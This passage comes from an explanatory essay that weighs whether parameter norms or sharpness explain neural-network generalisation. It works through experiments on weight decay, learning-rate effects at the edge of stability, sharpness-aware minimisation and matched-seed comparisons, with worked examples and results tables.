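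The reverse can also happen, and a linear model with two weights shows two ways in which a penalty can fail. Suppose the only training example has input (3, 4) and target 5, and the loss is half the squared error. Gradient descent from zero moves the weights only in the direction of the input, so it stops at (0.6, 0.8), which is the exact solution with the smallest norm. With a penalty of ½λ‖w‖², the solution becomes

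w = 5 × (3, 4) / (25 + λ)

If λ is 0.01, the weights are (0.5998, 0.7997). The penalty has almost no effect because the optimiser already keeps the norm as low as it can. If λ is 25, the weights are (0.3, 0.4) and the output is 2.5 instead of 5, so the penalty stops the model from fitting the data. We can't tell from either failure whether the norm could rank models trained in different ways.

When a penalty improves generalisation, the cause is also unclear, because the penalty changes the whole course of training as well as the final norm, and the improvement may come from either.

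### How weight decay works

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, tried to separate these two effects. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with small and large learning rates. After 250 epochs they lowered every learning rate to 0.001. Runs with the same weight decay then reached the same parameter norm and training loss, but only those that had started with a large learning rate reached the lowest test error.

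This is good evidence against the simplest capacity explanation, that weight decay helps because the final network has a small parameter norm. However, the parameter norm may be the wrong norm for this test. Batch normalisation makes the size of many weights irrelevant to the network's function, so networks with equal parameter norms may have different path norms or margins.

D'Angelo and colleagues propose that weight decay works by keeping the training noise alive. The noise in each step of SGD is roughly proportional to the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores. For two classes and a margin of z, this derivative has size 1/(1 + e^z), which is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.0001 at a margin of 9.21. Without weight decay, the weights and margins keep growing and the noise dies out. Weight decay combined with a large learning rate holds the training loss above zero, so the noise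 continues. They conjecture that the average network under this noise is a stationary point of

L(w) + ½λ‖w‖² + ησ² × average of ‖g‖²

where η is the learning rate, σ is the typical size of the derivative above, and g is the slope of the network's output with respect to its weights. They call the square root of the last average the Jacobian norm.

This account supports the perturbation position more than the norm position. With squared loss and an exact fit, the average of ‖g‖² equals the Hessian trace, so weight decay would help by allowing noise to reduce a quantity closely related to sharpness. In the experiments, networks with the same product ηλ had similar test errors and similar Jacobian norms. But on Tiny-ImageNet, test error was lowest when ηλ was about 0.005 and rose at higher values, even though the Jacobian norm kept falling.

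These results are for a running average of the weights. When D'Angelo and colleagues removed the noise by lowering the learning rate instead, the final Jacobian norms followed the opposite trend, possibly because the change in learning rate also changed the noise. The mechanism is therefore still a conjecture, but the finding that networks with equal norms can have different test errors doesn't depend on it.

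Weight decay can also help when there is no generalisation gap to reduce. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a GPT-2 language model with 124 million weights on so much text that almost none of it was repeated. The gap was close to zero even without weight decay, but weight decay still lowered the final training loss. Their explanation is that the optimiser changes the direction of the weight vector at a rate proportional to the learning rate divided by the norm, η/‖w‖. Halving the norm therefore has much the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

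To test whether weight decay helps by changing the size of the steps, D'Angelo and colleagues trained the model without it but adjusted the learning rate so that η/‖w‖ matched the earlier runs. The loss curves then matched throughout training, though only with 32-bit numbers. In the less precise bfloat16 format, the run diverged. In this case the smaller norm matters because it changes the step size, not because it affects capacity. They conclude that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser, but a few image networks and a small language model are too little evidence for such a general claim.

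### Raising the learning rate

Changing the learning rate can move the norm and sharpness in opposite directions, which makes it useful for comparing them. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, without momentum or weight decay. Their basic network had two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units and trained on the first 5,000 images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Within each configuration, every run started from the same weights and stopped at the same training loss. They measured sharpness as the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

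If s is the highest sharpness that training would reach with infinitely small steps, the stability limit of 2/η on this eigenvalue starts to matter at a critical learning rate of about

η = 2/s

For example, if s is 100, the critical learning rate is 0.02. Matveev and colleagues found that the final norm and sharpness hardly changed with the learning rate η when it was below the critical value. Above that value, with squared loss, sharpness fell along the curve 2/η as η increased, while the parameter norm generally rose. With cross-entropy, sharpness also fell but ended below that curve. The sum of absolute weights and the nuclear norm behaved like the parameter norm, and adaptive sharpness also fell as η increased.

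The trade-off appeared in convolutional networks, a small ResNet and vision transformers, but not in every setting. In wider networks on MNIST, the norm first fell and then stayed nearly constant. When the initial weights were ten times their usual size, the final norm decreased with the learning rate.

Test error was never lowest in the low-norm regime. The best test result came at an intermediate learning rate in about half of the nearly 50 configurations, though some of these cases were borderline. Where the best result was clearly at one extreme, it was always at high learning rates, where sharpness was low. On CIFAR-10, the best rate depended on the setting. The basic network did best at high rates with squared loss but at an intermediate rate with cross-entropy. Networks with four or six hidden layers did best at intermediate rates even with squared loss.

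Matveev and colleagues explain the intermediate optimum with a two-weight model whose output is w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂. The model trains on one example, with x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 3 and target 1. In the true distribution, the target is x₁ + x₂ plus noise of variance 1. The solutions that fit the training example exactly satisfy 0.5w₁² + 3w₂² = 1, and their sharpness is 4(0.25w₁² + 9w₂²). Three of these solutions compare as follows when the inputs are normally distributed with variance 1.

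| Exact solution | w₁², w₂² | Squared parameter norm | Sharpness | Expected test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm | 0, 0.33 | 0.33 | 12 | 1.22 |
| Lowest test loss | 0.86, 0.19 | 1.05 | 7.7 | 0.84 |
| Lowest sharpness | 2, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 |

The solution with the smallest norm puts all its weight on the larger input, and the one with the lowest sharpness puts it all on the smaller input. The solution that generalises best uses both inputs. A learning rate of about 0.26 limits sharpness to 7.7, so gradient descent can end near this solution without any penalty. The model shows that minimising either the norm or the sharpness need not give the best generalisation, but its ranking of the two extremes doesn't hold in general. In a second simple model, of classification, the flattest classifier had a lower expected error than the one with the largest margin.

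Test error often improved as the norm rose, which is the main difficulty for the view that lowering the norm improves generalisation. Defenders of this view can point to the configurations where very high learning rates made test error worse, since the norm was still rising there while sharpness was falling. They can also object that the experiments did not divide the norms by the margin. Defenders of sharpness can point to the improvement just above the critical learning rate, but sharpness alone can't explain why test error got worse at very high rates. The learning rate changes both the norm and sharpness and may also affect generalisation in other ways, so the experiments can't show that either one caused the improvement.

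If penalising the norm or the sharpness doesn't help, that is only weak evidence that the quantity doesn't affect generalisation. Gradient descent already tends towards a small norm at low learning rates and limits sharpness at high ones, so an explicit penalty on the same quantity may not reduce it much further.

### Perturbing only the normalisation layers

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is the most direct attempt to improve generalisation by lowering sharpness. It computes each step from the gradient at weights perturbed by a distance ρ. SAM often improves test accuracy, but *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (Müller, Rolnick and colleagues, 2023) found that it can do so without producing a flatter network.

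They perturbed only the scales and shifts that normalisation layers apply to their outputs, typically about 0.1% of a network's weights, but the optimiser still trained all the weights. The table gives results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs. Sharpness is the worst-case adaptive sharpness of Andriushchenko and colleagues, with normalised scores.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Sharpness, radius 0.003 | Sharpness, radius 0.005 |
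|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 80.7% | 0.071 | 0.201 |
| SAM, all weights | 83.1% | 0.048 | 0.139 |
| SAM, normalisation layers only | 84.2% | 0.090 | 0.296 |
| Adaptive SAM, normalisation layers only | 84.1% | 0.078 | 0.283 |

Müller and colleagues found that ordinary SAM gave a flatter and more accurate network than SGD. When SAM perturbed only the normalisation layers, the network was more accurate than either of these, even though it was also sharper. SAM can therefore improve accuracy without lowering sharpness over all the weights. The restricted version was also sharper than ordinary SAM by most of the other measures they tried.

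Perturbing a random selection of the same number of weights gave only 81.0%, so perturbing fewer weights doesn't explain the gain. The restricted version also beat ordinary SAM whether weight decay covered all the weights, all except those in the normalisation layers, or none. Its advantage was large for a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 (69.1% against 66.6%) but inconsistent on ImageNet, where a vision transformer trained with AdamW reached 71.4% with the restricted version and 71.5% with ordinary SAM.

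A defender of sharpness can answer that some directions in weight space matter more than others. A normalisation scale multiplies one feature in the next layer's input, so perturbing it tests whether the network tolerates changes in that feature. Petzka and colleagues' theory links the generalisation gap to this kind of tolerance. The restricted version may make the network flat in these few directions while leaving it sharp in the rest. This is plausible, but a sharpness measure would then have to specify the important directions in advance, which adaptive sharpness over all the weights doesn't do.

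The experiment provides less evidence about norms. Several restricted versions produced larger normalisation scales, so generalisation improved while at least part of the parameter norm increased. Müller and colleagues note that larger scales need not mean a different function, because later weights can compensate. The view that lower norms improve generalisation could therefore still hold if a rescaling-invariant norm fell at the same time.

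In Wen and colleagues' two-layer networks with biases, SAM found much flatter solutions that generalised worse. The opposite can also happen, with SAM improving generalisation while sharpness rises.

### Ten matched seeds

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis compared weight decay, data augmentation and SAM on the same networks, as well as SAM combined with either of the other two. For each of ten random seeds, every version of a network started from the same weights and saw the training data in the same order. The table gives average results for ResNet18. A higher value of relative flatness means a sharper minimum.

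| Training | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-10 relative flatness | CIFAR-100 test accuracy | CIFAR-100 relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 34.6 | 53.0% | 32.1 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 59.8 | 52.1% | 137 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 75.1 | 55.6% | 124 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 88.8 | 54.3% | 360 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 2,903 | 69.7% | 2,767 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 4,971 | 70.5% | 4,197 |

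Every intervention raised both sharpness and the Fisher-Rao norm on both datasets, and all except weight decay alone also improved test accuracy on both. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the networks started from pretrained weights, SAM alone gave a more conventional result, lowering the Fisher-Rao norm from 0.479 to 0.427 and raising test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%.

Matching the seeds gives the networks the same starting point, but it doesn't make them fit the training data equally well. On CIFAR-10, the baseline classified every training image correctly, with a training loss of about 0.0001, while the augmented networks had a training accuracy of about 99%. Each misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so an error rate of 1% implies an average loss of at least 0.007, about 70 times the baseline's.

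This difference could account for much of the rise in sharpness. Relative flatness in the last layer depends on terms of the form p(1 − p), where p is a predicted probability. The term rises from about 0.0001 when p is 0.9999 to about 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so a modest loss of confidence can raise sharpness about a hundredfold without any change in the weights' sensitivity. Jiang and colleagues left out augmentation because of a similar problem with training loss.

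SAM without augmentation provides a cleaner comparison, because it also reached a training accuracy of 100% on CIFAR-10, but the doubling of relative flatness could still come from a fall in average confidence from 0.9999 to 0.9998. The study is strong evidence that practitioners shouldn't reject a training method for producing a sharper network, but weaker evidence that sharpness fails to predict generalisation among networks with the same training loss.

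A further experiment on CIFAR-10 varied SAM's radius, ρ. With ρ at 0.0025, the network was flatter than the baseline and slightly more accurate, at 73.3%. With ρ at 0.25, it was far sharper and reached 83.5%. At 0.5, the optimiser could no longer fit the data: training accuracy was only about 64%, and test accuracy fell to 62.9%. Because the penalty hampered training, this last result is not evidence against flatness, just as the result with a large penalty in the two-weight example was not evidence against small norms.

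Weight decay alone also seems to fail as a norm penalty, but the test was weak. The learning rate was 0.001 and the weight decay was 0.0005, so their product ηλ was 0.0000005, ten thousand times smaller than the best value D'Angelo and colleagues found on Tiny-ImageNet. The best product may differ between datasets and optimiser settings, but at this value weight decay probably had little chance to improve generalisation by either of the proposed routes.

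Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with random labels and got a result closer to what the perturbation position predicts. Training loss stayed between 0.00010 and 0.00011 however many labels they randomised, but relative flatness rose from 33.7 with true labels to 47.1 with all labels randomised, which means the networks that had memorised random labels were sharper. The Fisher-Rao norm rose far more, from 0.03 to 283, but much of that increase reflects prediction errors, because they computed the norm with the original labels, most of which the network trained on fully random labels gets wrong.

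Sharpness can also change while the generalisation gap stays at zero. In a simpler task, small networks had to separate two rings of points. As Mason-Williams and colleagues moved the rings closer together, both sharpness measures rose, although every network classified all the training and test points correctly. They suggest that a tighter boundary between classes requires a sharper solution, but leave open how the training method, the learned function and sharpness are causally related.
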